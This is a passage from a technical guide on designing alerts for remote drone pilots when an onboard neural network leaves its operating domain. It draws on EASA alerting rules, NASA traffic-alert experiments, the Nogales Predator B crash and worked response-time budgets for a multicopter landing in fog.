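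For the fog alert, the comparable distinction is between "stop the descent" and "decide whether to continue". This distinction is easier to make for traffic alerts, because the traffic system can calculate from two flight paths when the aircraft will come too close. An ODD monitor cannot predict whether or when the network will make a mistake, so it can only base the urgency on the time until the drone acts on the network's output.

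More alert levels would not necessarily help. Williams and colleagues showed 32 drone pilots the traffic symbols after their flights, without text or sound. Only 17 recognised the corrective symbol, and only 20 recognised the warning symbol.

### Alerting before the limit

An early alert gives the pilot more time, but sometimes the system will not go on to reach the limit. Fern describes the same compromise for traffic, where earlier thresholds may prevent more losses of well clear but also lead to more unnecessary manoeuvres.

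How much time an early alert gains depends on how fast conditions change:

lead time = (early threshold − limit) / rate of change.

Suppose a traffic detector needs at least 400 lux and the early alert comes at 600 lux. If the light fades by 20 lux a minute at dusk, the pilot has ten minutes to finish the flight. Suppose instead that the multicopter gives an early fog alert at a contrast of 0.22 rather than 0.20. If contrast falls by 0.04 a second as the drone enters the fog, the pilot gains half a second.

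In the earlier model of 10,000 descents, contrast falls below 0.22 in about 1,700 but below 0.20 in only 590, so gaining that half-second would give the pilot about 1,100 unnecessary early alerts. Early alerts therefore suit gradual or predictable changes, such as fading light or an approaching height limit. For fog, earlier information, such as a weather report for the landing site, would be more useful than a more sensitive contrast threshold.

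An early alert should be no more urgent than the response it needs. In airliners, a caution may precede a time-critical warning, and under EASA's guidance the two should be presented consistently. But if the pilot only has to monitor the situation, the definitions suggest an advisory. Williams and colleagues made this argument about the preventive traffic alert, which DO-365B classes as a caution even though it requires no manoeuvre.

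The researchers tested the change by giving 16 pilots the preventive alert as a caution and 16 as an advisory. Five pilots, two of them in the advisory group, manoeuvred in response to the preventive alert itself, so the milder class did not prevent unnecessary action. With these five excluded, the advisory group lost well clear in 6 of 111 encounters in which the other aircraft climbed or descended towards the drone, and the caution group in 7 of 100. The two groups' response times to the subsequent warning were equivalent to within about 3 seconds.

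The researchers call these results preliminary. Three seconds is also a large margin for the multicopter, which has only 14 seconds between the alert and commitment. In every encounter that required a manoeuvre, a stronger alert followed the advisory. The experiment therefore supports using an early advisory before a warning, but not on its own.

### Several alerts at once

EASA's guidance puts time-critical warnings first, then other warnings, cautions and advisories. Designers may also need to rank alerts within each class, and should document their reasons. One obvious way is to rank them by time to harm, so a fog warning with 14 seconds left before harm would come before a warning that the drone will reach an obstacle in 30 seconds.

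The system should check that its recommended actions are compatible, because the order of the alerts alone does not determine what the pilot should do. For example, if the recommended response to fog is to stop and climb, but another aircraft is passing overhead, climbing risks a collision. The system should then recommend only stopping.

Airliner rules are also designed for alerts from a single aircraft. A remote pilot who supervises five drones may receive a fog warning from one and low-battery cautions from three others. The station has to rank alerts across the fleet, because a separate list for each drone would leave the pilot to do the ranking.

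Inhibition means preventing an alert from appearing, not clearing one already displayed. EASA recommends it when an alert could dangerously distract the crew or gives them no information they need, and when one higher-level alert can replace several caused by the same event. During the multicopter's last 30 metres of descent, the station could hold back the route adviser's advisory and show it after landing if it still applies. Below 10 metres, the station should inhibit the instruction to stop the descent before commitment, because the pilot can no longer do so. If the drone can still abort safely in another way, the pilot needs a new warning with the instruction for that abort.

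EASA expects analysis and tests to show that delaying or inhibiting alerts does not harm safety. For a drone, these should cover cases where the information about the phase of flight is wrong. If the height reading is 8 metres when the multicopter is at 25, the inhibition would remove the fog warning while the pilot could still use it.

Grouping alerts matters because fog can put several functions outside their domains at once. The landing network, the traffic camera and camera navigation may each trigger an alert within a few seconds, and a pilot who reads them one by one could take them for three separate faults. A single alert could instead report possible fog, list the three functions and give the first action. Low contrast in several cameras would also be better evidence of fog than low contrast in one, which might just have a dirty lens.

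The station should alert the pilot without waiting for all three monitors. It can show the landing warning at once and add the other functions as their monitors respond. Each function should stay on the list until its own monitor reports that the function is back inside its domain, since the fog may clear for one camera before another.

The group can also be more urgent than any of its members. Suppose the multicopter has lost satellite positioning and uses camera navigation to hover. Fog then takes away both the landing function and the means of stopping safely, so the caution for an automatic stop is no longer urgent enough. The designer has to apply the five questions again to the combined loss.

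### Whether a status display would be enough

A designer could object that instead of an alert, the station needs only a small indicator showing whether each AI function is inside its domain. Most departures do no immediate harm, and many alerts would be false. An indicator would inform pilots without interrupting them or reducing their trust in other alerts.

Williams and colleagues' experiment is a fair test of this idea because their advisory was close to a status display. The traffic symbol changed from an outline to solid white, with no sound or text message. In encounters where the other aircraft later climbed or descended towards the drone, pilots in the advisory group called out the traffic late (more than 2 seconds after the symbol changed) 24% of the time, compared with 4% for the caution group. In a sample of the advisory group's late calls, the median delay was almost 12 seconds.

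A delay of that length would hardly matter in cruise, where the indicator could replace many alerts. During the final descent, it would take up nearly all of the 14 seconds before the drone commits to a landing spot. Noticing late was acceptable for the traffic pilots because another alert followed if the danger grew, but a pilot with only a status display would get no such alert.

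## What the pilot should see and hear

In an airliner, an alert's class largely determines how it looks and sounds. Under CS 25.1322, warnings and cautions must attract the crew's attention through at least two of three senses: sight, hearing and touch. FAA (2022) sets the same requirement for US airliners. Most of the detail in the table comes from EASA's guidance, AMC 25.1322. A master alert is a light or sound common to all alerts of one class. It shows how urgent the problem is, and a separate message identifies the problem.

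| | Warning | Caution | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses | At least two | At least two | Normally one, usually sight |
| Colour | Red | Amber or yellow | Any colour except red or green, and distinct from cautions |
| Position | Master light in the primary field of view | Same as for a warning | Where the pilot regularly looks |
| Sound | Repeats until the pilot acknowledges it or the condition ends | May stop after one presentation | None needed; at most one presentation |

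The light and the sound should start together. EASA calls the most urgent warnings time-critical. A master alert is too slow for these, so each condition needs its own message in the primary field of view and its own voice message or tone. The fog warning probably belongs in this group, since the pilot has only about 5 seconds to spare.

The primary field of view is the area a pilot can see by moving only the eyes. EASA centres it on a line 15 degrees below the horizontal. Its optimum extent is 15 degrees to either side, and its maximum is 35 degrees. U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) quotes similar guidance for small aeroplanes. Some messages may be acceptable up to 35 degrees away if they come with either a unique tone or a master light within 15 degrees, and a pilot has evaluated the arrangement.

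These angles are easy to exceed at a desk. On a screen 70 centimetres from the pilot's eyes, 15 degrees is 19 centimetres from where the pilot is looking, and 35 degrees is 49 centimetres. If two 24-inch monitors stand side by side and the pilot faces the middle of one, the middle of the other is about 37 degrees away, so an alert that appears only there is outside even the 35-degree maximum.

EASA also recommends that a master light span at least 1 degree, that a time-critical warning cover at least 2 square degrees, and that letters be at least 1/200 of the viewing distance. Viewed from 70 centimetres, the minimums are a light 1.2 centimetres across, a message box of about 2.4 by 1.2 centimetres, and letters of 3.5 millimetres. A box of the minimum size could still be hard to notice over a busy camera picture.

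### Acknowledging and silencing

Acknowledging a warning normally stops the sound and the flashing but leaves the message on the display. If the pilot can also clear the message before the condition ends, the system should let the pilot recall it. The alert should then re-arm, so that it warns the pilot again if the aircraft enters another patch of fog.

EASA says sounds for time-critical warnings should repeat, with no way to cancel them, until the alerting condition ends, unless they interfere with the pilot's response. The designer therefore has to define the condition carefully. If it is "fog", the voice warning will keep repeating after the pilot has stopped the descent and is trying to decide what to do next. A better definition is "descending towards a spot chosen outside the ODD". That condition ends when the drone stops descending, and a silent amber message can then replace the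 warning.

Pilots may also want to turn off an alert that keeps sounding for no reason. CS 25.1322 requires a way to do this when the alerting system has failed and is interfering with safe flight. Pilots must not be able to operate the control by accident or habit, and the display must show clearly that the alert is off. The volume buttons on a tablet meet neither condition. Pilots using the fog monitor will have good reason to mute it even when nothing has failed, because about five in six of its alerts are false.

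### "Visual or auditory" in EASA's AI guidance

In Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA suggests visual or auditory alerts as a way to meet objective HF-31, on diagnosing failures. Under a literal reading, a red message without sound would satisfy HF-31 but break the stricter rule that alerts must use two senses.

The two texts are compatible if "or" only lists options. HF-31 covers every failure of an AI-based system, including minor ones that warrant an advisory, for which alerting one sense is enough. EASA also expects the alerts to fit the existing rules. For an airliner, those rules include CS 25.1322, so the alerts must meet it too. For a drone they may not, so a developer could fairly claim that a silent warning follows the guidance.

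A silent alert would be a poor choice. In the traffic experiment by Williams and colleagues, pilots who received a silent symbol noticed it late six times as often as those who received a full caution. The two alerts also differed in colour and text, so sound may not explain the whole gap. But a silent alert relies on the pilot looking at the right screen, and the out-of-domain alert is needed largely because the pilot might not be.

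### How a remote pilot station differs from a cockpit

Cockpit rules are still the sensible place to start. Kaliardos and colleagues cite an FAA advisory circular that recommends them as a starting point for drone control stations, and add that following them might have prevented many drone accidents. Hobbs and Shively write in *Human Factor Challenges of Remotely Piloted Aircraft* that some problems with station interfaces arose because designers ignored an existing cockpit principle, while others may show that no suitable guidance existed. NASA set up a programme to develop guidelines for control stations, and Hobbs and Beth Lyall published the guidelines in 2016.

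In *Human performance considerations for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* (2015), a paper for a panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization, Shively, Hobbs and colleagues point out that pilots without the sensory cues of a cockpit may find it harder to notice and correct their own mistakes. UNSW's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2019) notes that real-time sound is not normally available when the drone is out of sight.

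Restoring the aircraft's sound can help remote pilots. Williams (2012), in *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience*, found that sound improved pilots' responses to engine failures in a simulated control station. This finding applies poorly to fog, because an engine sounds different when it fails, whereas a neural network makes no sound and a multicopter sounds much the same in fog as in clear air. The designer of an out-of-domain alert therefore has to invent the cue.

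Shively and colleagues observe that some remote pilot stations already resemble control rooms more than cockpits, and that pilots can spend long periods with little to do before the workload rises suddenly. A pilot may be looking at another monitor, talking to a colleague or standing at the back of the room when an alert occurs. Sound reaches the pilot in each case, provided it does not come only through a headset that the pilot has taken off.

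Some pilots fly with video goggles, which hide all other displays. AMC 25.1322 covers a comparable case, the head-up display, which projects flight data into a pilot's forward view. EASA notes that a pilot looking through one may miss alerts on the panel below, so time-critical warnings have to appear on both the head-up display and the panel. For the same reason, the fog warning should appear inside the goggles.

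Red and amber are also less distinctive at a drone station than they should be. CS 25.1322 limits their use for anything other than alerts, so that crews do not become used to them. EASA accepts exceptions, such as weather radar, where there is an operational need. A landing display that shades obstructed ground red and clear ground green might qualify. But over a cluttered site, much of the screen would be red even when nothing was wrong, so hatching would probably work better.

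Delay on the C2 link can also mislead the pilot, a problem that cockpit guidance does not need to cover. The video may arrive after the alert because the system has to compress it. If the video is a second late, the pilot reads "image contrast low", sees a picture that still looks clear, and concludes that the alert is false. The station could avoid this by showing the image that triggered the alert, or at least by marking the video as delayed.

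### The Predator B crash near Nogales

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to US Customs and Border Protection, describes an accident in which a control station's alerts were inadequate. One of the agency's Predator B aircraft crashed near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006. The aircraft, which could weigh up to 10,000 pounds, came down within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

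The station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. The same lever controlled the engine's fuel valve on the pilot's console and the camera's iris on the other. When his console locked up, the pilot transferred control to the camera console without first matching the levers, a step the checklist required. The camera console's lever was in its middle position, which was normal for the camera but shut off the fuel once that console was flying the aircraft.

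The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The investigation found several reasons:

- Engine data normally turned red on the pilot's head-up display when they fell below normal. The camera console did not usually show them, because the camera operator had no use for them.
- Another display carried fault messages, but it held a great deal of information, including several highlighted warnings in no order of priority.
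- The station used one tone for every fault, so the sound could not identify an engine failure.
- The system gave no message for a locked console. The pilot found it hard to judge whether the second console had locked up too, most likely because its head-up display was blank.

The second console was working. The NTSB said the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. It recommended adequate visual and aural indications of safety-critical faults, presented in order of priority.

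The Board gave the probable cause of the crash as the pilot's failure to use the checklist, together with the absence of a flight instructor from the station, and it listed the repeated lock-ups as a factor. The poor alerts did not cause the crash, but they took away the pilot's chance to recover. The aircraft also had an ordinary engine failure, with no AI involved, so the case does not show how pilots react to a function that seems to be working.

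It does show that alerting two senses is not enough. The station signaled faults with both a tone and highlighted messages, so a designer could have said it met the two-sense rule. But the console the pilot was using had no sound or message specific to the engine.

### Making the sound audible

AMC 25.1322 gives these values for tones:

- frequencies between 200 and 4,500 hertz, away from those that dominate the background noise
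- a starting level 20 to 30 decibels above the background
- a rise and fall lasting 20 to 30 milliseconds each, to avoid startling the crew
- fewer than ten different tones, each differing from the others in more than one respect, such as pitch and rhythm

Suppose a control room has a background level of 40 decibels at night and 60 during a busy afternoon, a tenfold difference in sound pressure. A fixed alert of 65 decibels would be 25 decibels above the noise at night but only 5 above it in the afternoon. An alert loud enough for the afternoon, at 80 to 90 decibels, would be painful to work with at night. EASA recommends automatic volume control and says that even the lowest setting should remain audible if the noise later increases.

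The pilot also has to be able to hear the alert with or without a headset. When several pilots share a room and alerts play over loudspeakers, most of the alerts each pilot hears concern someone else's drone. One solution is to play the alert through the headset when the pilot is wearing it and through a speaker at that pilot's desk otherwise. The station then needs to detect whether the pilot is wearing the headset, and should use both if it cannot detect this.

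Pilots can miss an audible alert while dealing with another problem. In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2014) asked 28 general aviation pilots to make two landings in a flight simulator, with an auditory alert during each. Every pilot noticed the alert in the landing where nothing else was wrong. In the other landing, the pilots were also dealing with windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and 11 of the 28 (39%) did not report the alert or react to it properly.

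Volume is unlikely to explain the difference, since everyone noticed the alert in the calm landing. The researchers attribute it to inattentional deafness, a failure to notice a sound while attention is fully occupied. Only three of the 11 had flown the calm landing first, which suggests that hearing the alert once in context makes it easier to notice later.

A remote pilot watching one uneventful descent is under far less strain than these pilots were, but one who is also handling a lost link on another drone may not be. The result is a reason to address missed alerts by adding a second sense rather than raising the volume. Vibration is an obvious candidate on a hand-held controller. EASA accepts touch as one of the two senses, though the pilot can feel the vibration only while holding the controller.

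### Tones, speech and the right aircraft

Tones are quick, but pilots have to remember what they mean, as the single tone at Nogales shows. Speech can name the problem wherever the pilot is looking, and it keeps the number of tones down. But speech is slower, so at 2.5 words a second, a ten-word message takes 4 seconds, during which the multicopter descends 8 metres. In an office, a spoken alert also competes with conversation, so a short tone beforehand helps the pilot tell them apart. The U.S. Department of Transportation lists a master sound followed by a voice message among the typical combinations for warnings.

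Shively and colleagues explicitly exclude the case of one pilot flying several aircraft, and cockpit rules don't need to cover which aircraft an alert refers to. For a pilot flying several drones, it seems better to use the tone for the alert's class, such as warning or caution, and a voice to identify the aircraft, as in "drone three". If each drone had its own warning and caution tones, five drones would need ten tones, which is already more than the recommended number.

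EASA's closest rule is that a crew should have no foreseeable way to mistake a fire warning for one engine for a fire in another. For drones, the same number or name should appear in the voice message, in the text, on the map and on the aircraft itself in the video window. It should also appear on the control that carries out the response, such as a button marked "Hover drone 3" next to the message. A single "hover" button that acts on whichever drone the pilot last selected would repeat the weakness of the Nogales lever, whose effect depended on which console was in control.

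EASA recommends playing one sound at a time and letting each finish, unless a more urgent alert would then come too late. Suppose three drones have low batteries and each spoken caution lasts 3 seconds. A fog warning played after all three cautions could start 9 seconds late, when the multicopter had already descended 18 metres, so it has to interrupt them. Fog may also reach two drones at once. Both warnings are in the same alert class, so the simplest solution is to combine them into one message: "Drones two and three, hover".

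### What the message should say

EASA recommends a fixed order for text messages: the general system, the part or location, and the nature of the problem, as in "HYD L LOW" for low pressure in the left hydraulic system. A time-critical voice message should identify the condition and prompt an immediate, almost instinctive response. It may also include instructions if necessary. Text and speech should match or at least convey the same information.

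An out-of-domain alert has to give the cause, the function the pilot can no longer rely on, and the action the pilot should take. Here are three possible messages for the multicopter as it enters the fog.

| Message | Cause | Lost function | Action | Left for the pilot to work out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI ODD EXCEEDED" | No | No | No | Which function, which limit and what to do |
| "LANDING SPOT SUSPECT. IMAGE CONTRAST LOW" | Yes | Yes | No | What to do before the drone commits |
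| "HOVER. LANDING SPOT SUSPECT. IMAGE CONTRAST LOW" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Why the contrast is low, once the drone has stopped |

The first message is written from the developer's point of view. It could work on a drone with one AI function and one possible response, because pilots could learn in training that it means "hover". On a drone that also uses AI to detect traffic and choose routes, the same words would call for a different response for each function. The message would also do little to meet the CS 25.1322 requirement that alerts help the crew identify the condition and determine the action.

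The second message suits a caution. If the multicopter has already stopped itself, the pilot must choose what to do next and needs facts more than an order. The message would be too slow as a warning, because the pilot would have to work out alone that "suspect" means they should hover.

The third is the best of the three for the final descent, and its order matters. Saying "drone three, hover" takes about 1.2 seconds, so the pilot knows what to do by the time the drone has descended about 2.4 metres. If the cause and the lost function came first, the pilot would hear "hover" about 2.4 seconds later, when the drone was nearly 5 metres lower. The instruction can be wrong, so the station should give it only when the drone can still hover safely. The drone may be unable to do so if it has lost its position.

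Spoken alerts also have to be understood in noise. EASA advises wording messages so that a missed word does not change the meaning, and it advises against starting a message with "don't". A pilot who misses the first word of "Don't descend" hears "descend". "Stop descent" has a milder form of the same problem, because the pilot may hear only "descent". "Hover" is a complete instruction in one word, and the voice can repeat it. "Suspect" is safer than "unreliable", which sounds like "reliable" if the pilot misses the first syllable.

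"Suspect" is also accurate. The landing spot may be safe, so calling it "unsafe" would be false in many descents, including most over wet roofs.

### When the monitor knows no cause

A monitor that compares images with the training data may find only that the current image is unusual. The message should then state that the cause is unknown, rather than include a guess: "HOVER. LANDING SPOT SUSPECT. CAUSE UNKNOWN". Without the last two words, the pilot might wait for the rest of the message or search the screen for the cause.

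The action in the message has to be right for every likely cause, so the designer can list the causes and check the action against each one. With fog, a dirty lens or a featureless surface below, hovering gives the pilot time and does little harm, so the message can include that instruction. For the traffic detector, there may be no action that is right for every cause. The message should then identify only the suspect function, and the procedure has to cover what the pilot should do.

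The station need not show further detail until the drone has stopped. It could then automatically open the correct checklist, as EASA notes some alerting systems do, with the choice between waiting, climbing and diverting. It could also show the measured contrast beside the camera picture.

### Marking outputs the pilot can no longer rely on

An alert does little good if the output it concerns still looks trustworthy. The multicopter's display might show a green patch for clear ground, with a target on the chosen landing spot and "98%" beside it. A warning elsewhere on the screen would then contradict the picture the pilot is watching. When an airliner's instrument fails, a failure flag marks the reading itself, in the same colours as alerts. The same method works when an AI system leaves its operating domain, even though nothing has failed.

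The designer must decide what to mark and what to remove. Removing everything leaves a blank area, which is ambiguous. The pilot at Nogales, for example, could not tell an empty display from a locked console. While the drone is still descending, a pilot also needs to know where it is going, even if the spot is a bad choice.

| Item on the display | While the drone is still descending | Once it is hovering |
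|---|---|---|
| Chosen landing spot | Keep, crossed out and labelled "suspect" | Remove |
| Confidence figure | Replace with dashes | Keep the dashes |
| Green shading for clear ground | Remove | Leave off |
| Camera picture | Keep | Keep, with the measured contrast |
| Height above the ground | Keep, next to the warning | Keep |

The display should remove the confidence figure immediately. If it only crosses out the "98%", the pilot can still read it, and a pilot who doubts the alert may take it as evidence that the network is right. The camera picture should stay because the camera is working and the pilot may use the picture to look for the cause of the alert.

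The display should show height next to the warning because the right action changes at 10 metres. Pankok, Bass and colleagues (2017), in *Considerations of Unmanned Aircraft System Procedures & Control Stations*, recommend that the control station show height above the ground, along with obstacles when the aircraft is flying low. Their advice is based on expert reviews of storyboards, not on trials with a working station, and concerns fixed-wing drones heavier than 55 pounds. Pilots of multicopters that land on unprepared ground need this information, if anything, more.

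### Showing that the function is back inside its domain

CS 25.1322 requires an alert to disappear when its condition ends. When an engine fire alert disappears, the meaning is clear enough. The fog warning could disappear because the air has cleared, but it could also disappear while the fog remains, because the pilot cleared the message, the station is inhibiting it, or the monitor has stopped sending data.

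A small, permanent status line for the landing function would let the pilot tell these cases apart. It could read "available", "suspect", "alert inhibited" or "no monitor data". It would not replace any alerts, but the pilot could check it when one disappears. "Available" can be green, since EASA reserves that color for normal conditions. If the design keeps the function off after one departure from its domain, the line should read "off" even in clear air.

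The AI system's return to its operating domain usually needs no sound. A pilot hovering and waiting for the fog to lift may want one, and a single soft tone would be enough. The station should delay the message until contrast has stayed above the upper limit for the full three seconds, or patchy fog will make the status flicker.

The old landing spot should not reappear when the status changes, because the network chose it from foggy images and clear air does not improve that choice. The display should show a label such as "searching" instead of a landing spot until the network has chosen again from new images.

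## The time the pilot needs, and what the aircraft does if no response comes

An out-of-domain alert prevents harm only if the monitor, the C2 link, the pilot and the aircraft all finish their parts in time. The time they need is a sum:

total = detection + downlink + noticing + understanding and deciding + commanding + uplink + aircraft response.

In the fog example, the drone descends from 40 to 10 metres at 2 metres per second, so the total must be less than 15 seconds. The table gives assumed values for a pilot watching only this drone and for one who is busy with a second drone when the alert arrives.

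| Step | Watching this drone | Busy with another |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 s | 1 s |
| Downlink | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Noticing | 2 s | 6 s |
| Understanding and deciding | 6 s | 6 s |
| Commanding | 1 s | 1 s |
| Uplink | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Aircraft response | 1 s | 1 s |
| **Total** | **12 s** | **16 s** |
| Height at which the drone stops | 16 m | 8 m |

Counted step by step, everything after detection takes 11 seconds, not the 9 assumed in earlier sections, so the undistracted pilot has 3 seconds to spare rather than 5. The busy pilot notices the alert 4 seconds later, and the drone commits to a landing spot before it stops. The alert was correct and clear, but it was not enough by itself to protect anyone.

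A designer can also start from the total time and calculate how high the fog must begin. If the drone commits at height *h* and descends at speed *v*, an alert with a total time of *t* works only if the fog begins above *h* + *vt*. With a total of 12 seconds, that is 34 metres, or 22 metres at half the speed. Halving the speed gives the pilot more time, but a descent from 60 metres then takes 60 seconds instead of 30 and uses more battery.

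### How long remote pilots take

Crewed aviation traditionally allows a pilot 1 second to recognise a problem in normal cruise and 3 seconds to respond, according to *Final Report for Piloting Multiple, Simultaneous UAS BVLOS* (Ljungren, 2023). Remote pilots have usually taken longer in simulations of traffic alerts, which are the main source of the times below.

In the NASA experiment by Monk and colleagues, pilots who received a spoken warning and a red symbol began to enter a command after 3.05 seconds on average and sent it after 8.06. Pilots who received only cautions began after 5.95 seconds and sent the command after 12.64. The time until the command was sent covers noticing, deciding and commanding, for which the fog budget allows 9 seconds.

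Entering the command takes up a large part of this time. In another NASA simulation, which Fern describes, pilots answered warnings in 7.7 to 10.4 seconds on average, depending on the display, and spent 4.2 to 6.1 of those seconds entering the manoeuvre. Fern suggests the pilots may have been responding about as fast as the controls allowed. In an earlier simulation, two displays loaded a suggested manoeuvre into the controls. Pilots using them took 2.2 and 3.3 seconds to enter the manoeuvre, compared with 7.7 and 8.8 seconds on the other two displays. The 1 second that the fog budget allows for entering the command is therefore realistic only if the pilot can stop the drone with a single button.

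Less urgent alerts produce slower responses. *UAS Pilot Traffic Avoidance Maneuver Preferences, Response Times, and ATC Interaction Decisions* (Williams, Caddigan and Zingale, 2018) reports that 32 pilots took an average of 16.6 to 20.1 seconds, depending on the display, from the first alert to the start of the aircraft's manoeuvre. Response times also differed by control station, averaging 16.1 seconds on one and 20.9 on the other, although the second station also controlled a slower aircraft. Pilots who called air traffic control before manoeuvring took less than 2 seconds longer than those who called afterwards, so the radio call probably explains little of the delay.

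Those pilots expected an encounter every few minutes. Williams (2019), in *Minimum Information Requirements for an Unmanned Aircraft System Detect-and-Avoid Traffic Display*, made the alerts less predictable. Another 32 pilots spent 45 minutes looking for fires and photographing them, and only two of the five traffic encounters required a manoeuvre. The researchers muted the sound for one of the two, and gave half of the pilots a master alert box in the primary field of view. These were the average response times:

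| | With sound | Without sound |
|---|---|---|
| With master alert box | 22.3 s | 27.8 s |
| Without master alert box | 19.6 s | 52.1 s |

The slowest recorded response took 66.6 seconds. In five of the 64 encounters, the pilot never noticed the alert. None of those five had a sound or a master alert box.

A real fog warning would be urgent and unexpected. The 2019 study's average of about 21 seconds with sound is probably too long for an instruction to hover, because its traffic alerts began as cautions and most pilots called air traffic control before manoeuvring. But 8 seconds may be too short, because each pilot in the experiment by Monk and colleagues had 60 encounters and knew that more were coming.

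None of these pilots had to respond to an AI function outside its operating domain. DLR's flights did include such a function, but Torens and colleagues split the work between two ground stations, one for the operator who supervised the flight and another for a payload operator who watched the neural network's output. If the out-of-domain alert goes to the payload operator, the time budget must also include the time that person takes to tell the pilot.

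### Why the average is not enough

Even when the average response fits the time budget, slower responses come too late. The analysis by Monk and colleagues covered 302 severe encounters. If about a third of these were in the full-warning group, the group's standard error of 0.29 seconds implies a standard deviation of about 3 seconds. If response times also followed a bell curve, one in 20 would take longer than about 13 seconds. Adding the 3 seconds for detection, the link and the aircraft gives about 16 seconds, which is too long for the fog example, even though these pilots were expecting alerts.

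Very slow responses are usually more common than a bell curve would predict. Suppose that half of all pilots send the command within 8 seconds and that the logarithm of the response time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average response then takes about 9 seconds, as in the fog budget, which leaves 3 of the 12 available seconds to spare. But 21% of responses take longer than 12 seconds, so the system would fail in about one foggy descent in five.

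To give 95% of these pilots enough time, the time budget would have to allow about 18 seconds for the pilot and 21 seconds in total, and the drone could descend at no more than 1.4 metres per second. For 99% of them, the limit would be just over 1 metre per second. These figures depend on the invented spread of response times, so a designer would need to measure the slow responses as well as the average.

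When calculating average response times, Williams counted each of the five unnoticed alerts as a response of 67 seconds. This is a reasonable way to keep them in the analysis, but no time limit would have been long enough for those pilots to respond. A report should therefore give the share of missed alerts alongside the average response time.

Measuring the whole interval from alert to command is also better than adding up slow values for each step. If the steps vary independently, a pilot will rarely be slow at all of them, and the sum will overestimate how long a slow response takes. But a tired or busy pilot may be slow at every step, and the designer cannot tell from separate measurements which case applies.

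### Drivers taking over from automation

Car drivers face a similar task when an automated system prompts them to take control. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took over faster in urgent situations and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and slower when they had been using a hand-held device. Takeover times also varied more between drivers in conditions with slower averages.

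The figure of 2.7 seconds does not carry over to remote pilots, because a driver can see the road, has the wheel and pedals within reach, and has no data link to wait for. The time a remote pilot needs probably also depends on what they were doing beforehand, since they too may be looking at something else when the alert comes.

Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, the car continues to drive after it issues a takeover demand. If the driver does not take over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing to a stop. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure. When the need for a takeover can be predicted, as at the end of the motorway, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point, even if the driver does nothing.

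That last rule is useful for drones because it bases the time budget on the machine's response. The designer adds up the times for detection, a fixed wait and the aircraft's own manoeuvre, and checks that the total is shorter than the time to harm. With a 10-second wait, the multicopter would need 12 seconds (1 for detection, 10 for the wait and 1 for the manoeuvre) and would stop at 16 metres without the pilot's help.

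The comparison with the car is weaker during the wait. A car approaching the end of a motorway is still inside its ODD and can drive normally for those 10 seconds. The multicopter is already outside the ODD of its landing network, and waiting is acceptable only because the network's output has no effect above 10 metres. A traffic detector outside its ODD might miss an aircraft at any moment, so the same wait would leave the drone unprotected.

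### When the automatic fallback should start

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on F-16 and F-35 fighters intervenes much later than a car does. It predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a terrain map and warns the pilot of an imminent collision. If the pilot does not respond, it takes control and flies the aircraft away from the ground. The manufacturer says the system has reduced the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots.

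Late intervention suits fighters because their pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system that acted early would keep interrupting them. Intervening late requires a good prediction of when the collision would happen. For the multicopter, the designer can instead use the commitment height to calculate the last moment to stop.

| When the automatic stop starts | Where the drone stops | Effect of a false alert |
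|---|---|---|
| As soon as the monitor triggers, at 38 m | 36 m | The drone pauses every time |
| 10 seconds later, at 18 m | 16 m | The pilot may have time to cancel the stop |
| At the last moment, at 12 m | 10 m | The pilot has the most time to cancel, but any error in height or delay makes the stop too late |

The multicopter should probably stop at once, since a short hover does little harm. At a contrast threshold of 0.20, about 500 of 10,000 descents would include an unnecessary pause. If that is too many, the designer can add a waiting time or improve the monitor.

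The pilot's command can also reach the drone just as the waiting time ends. An undistracted pilot takes 9 seconds to send a command, and the link adds 0.5 seconds each way, so the command arrives 10 seconds after the monitor triggers. With a 10-second wait, the automatic stop begins at the same moment. If the pilot has just told the drone to climb, the software needs a rule for whether to climb or stop.

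### Authority and the return of control

When the aircraft starts a fallback on its own, the pilot may still be responsible for the result. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues point out in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that when a machine has the authority and a person has the responsibility, the person has the additional task of monitoring the machine. A pilot who remains responsible for the multicopter has to check that it has stopped. The station can make this easier by showing "stopping" until the measured rate of descent reaches zero, and then "hovering".

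In a workable order of authority for the landing function, the automatic stop overrides the landing network, and the pilot can override the automatic stop only with a new command such as "climb" or "divert". A "continue landing" command that the pilot sent before seeing the alert should not cancel the stop, even if it arrives afterwards. To apply this rule, the drone needs the time at which the pilot sent each command.

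If the designer has chosen a waiting time, the pilot should also know how much of it remains. A message such as "Automatic hover in 6 seconds" lets the pilot plan around the manoeuvre. Without that information, the pilot could mistake the drone's automatic stop for the result of a command, or send a second command that conflicts with it.

Control should return to the landing function in a fixed order. The monitor reports that conditions are back inside the ODD, the network chooses a new landing spot, and the pilot then approves the descent. The drone should not resume its descent automatically when the contrast improves, because the pilot may already have decided to divert. When crews in Ljungren's project transferred a drone from one person to another, the first said "your controls" and the second replied "my controls". A command from the pilot and a confirmation from the drone would serve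 the same purpose.

Hovering is safe only as long as the battery lasts. Suppose the multicopter has enough charge for 4 minutes of flight, needs 2.5 minutes to reach another landing site and must keep 30 seconds in reserve. It can hover for 60 seconds. If the pilot has not responded by then, the aircraft should leave for the other site, provided it can land there without the suspect network. A fallback therefore often needs a second stage, and the station should show when that stage will begin.

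### If the C2 link fails before the alert arrives

An alert that depends on the C2 link can fail without anyone at the station noticing. If the link drops as the multicopter enters the fog, the monitor triggers, but the pilot sees no message and could not send a command. The monitor and the fallback therefore have to work on board, without data from the ground.

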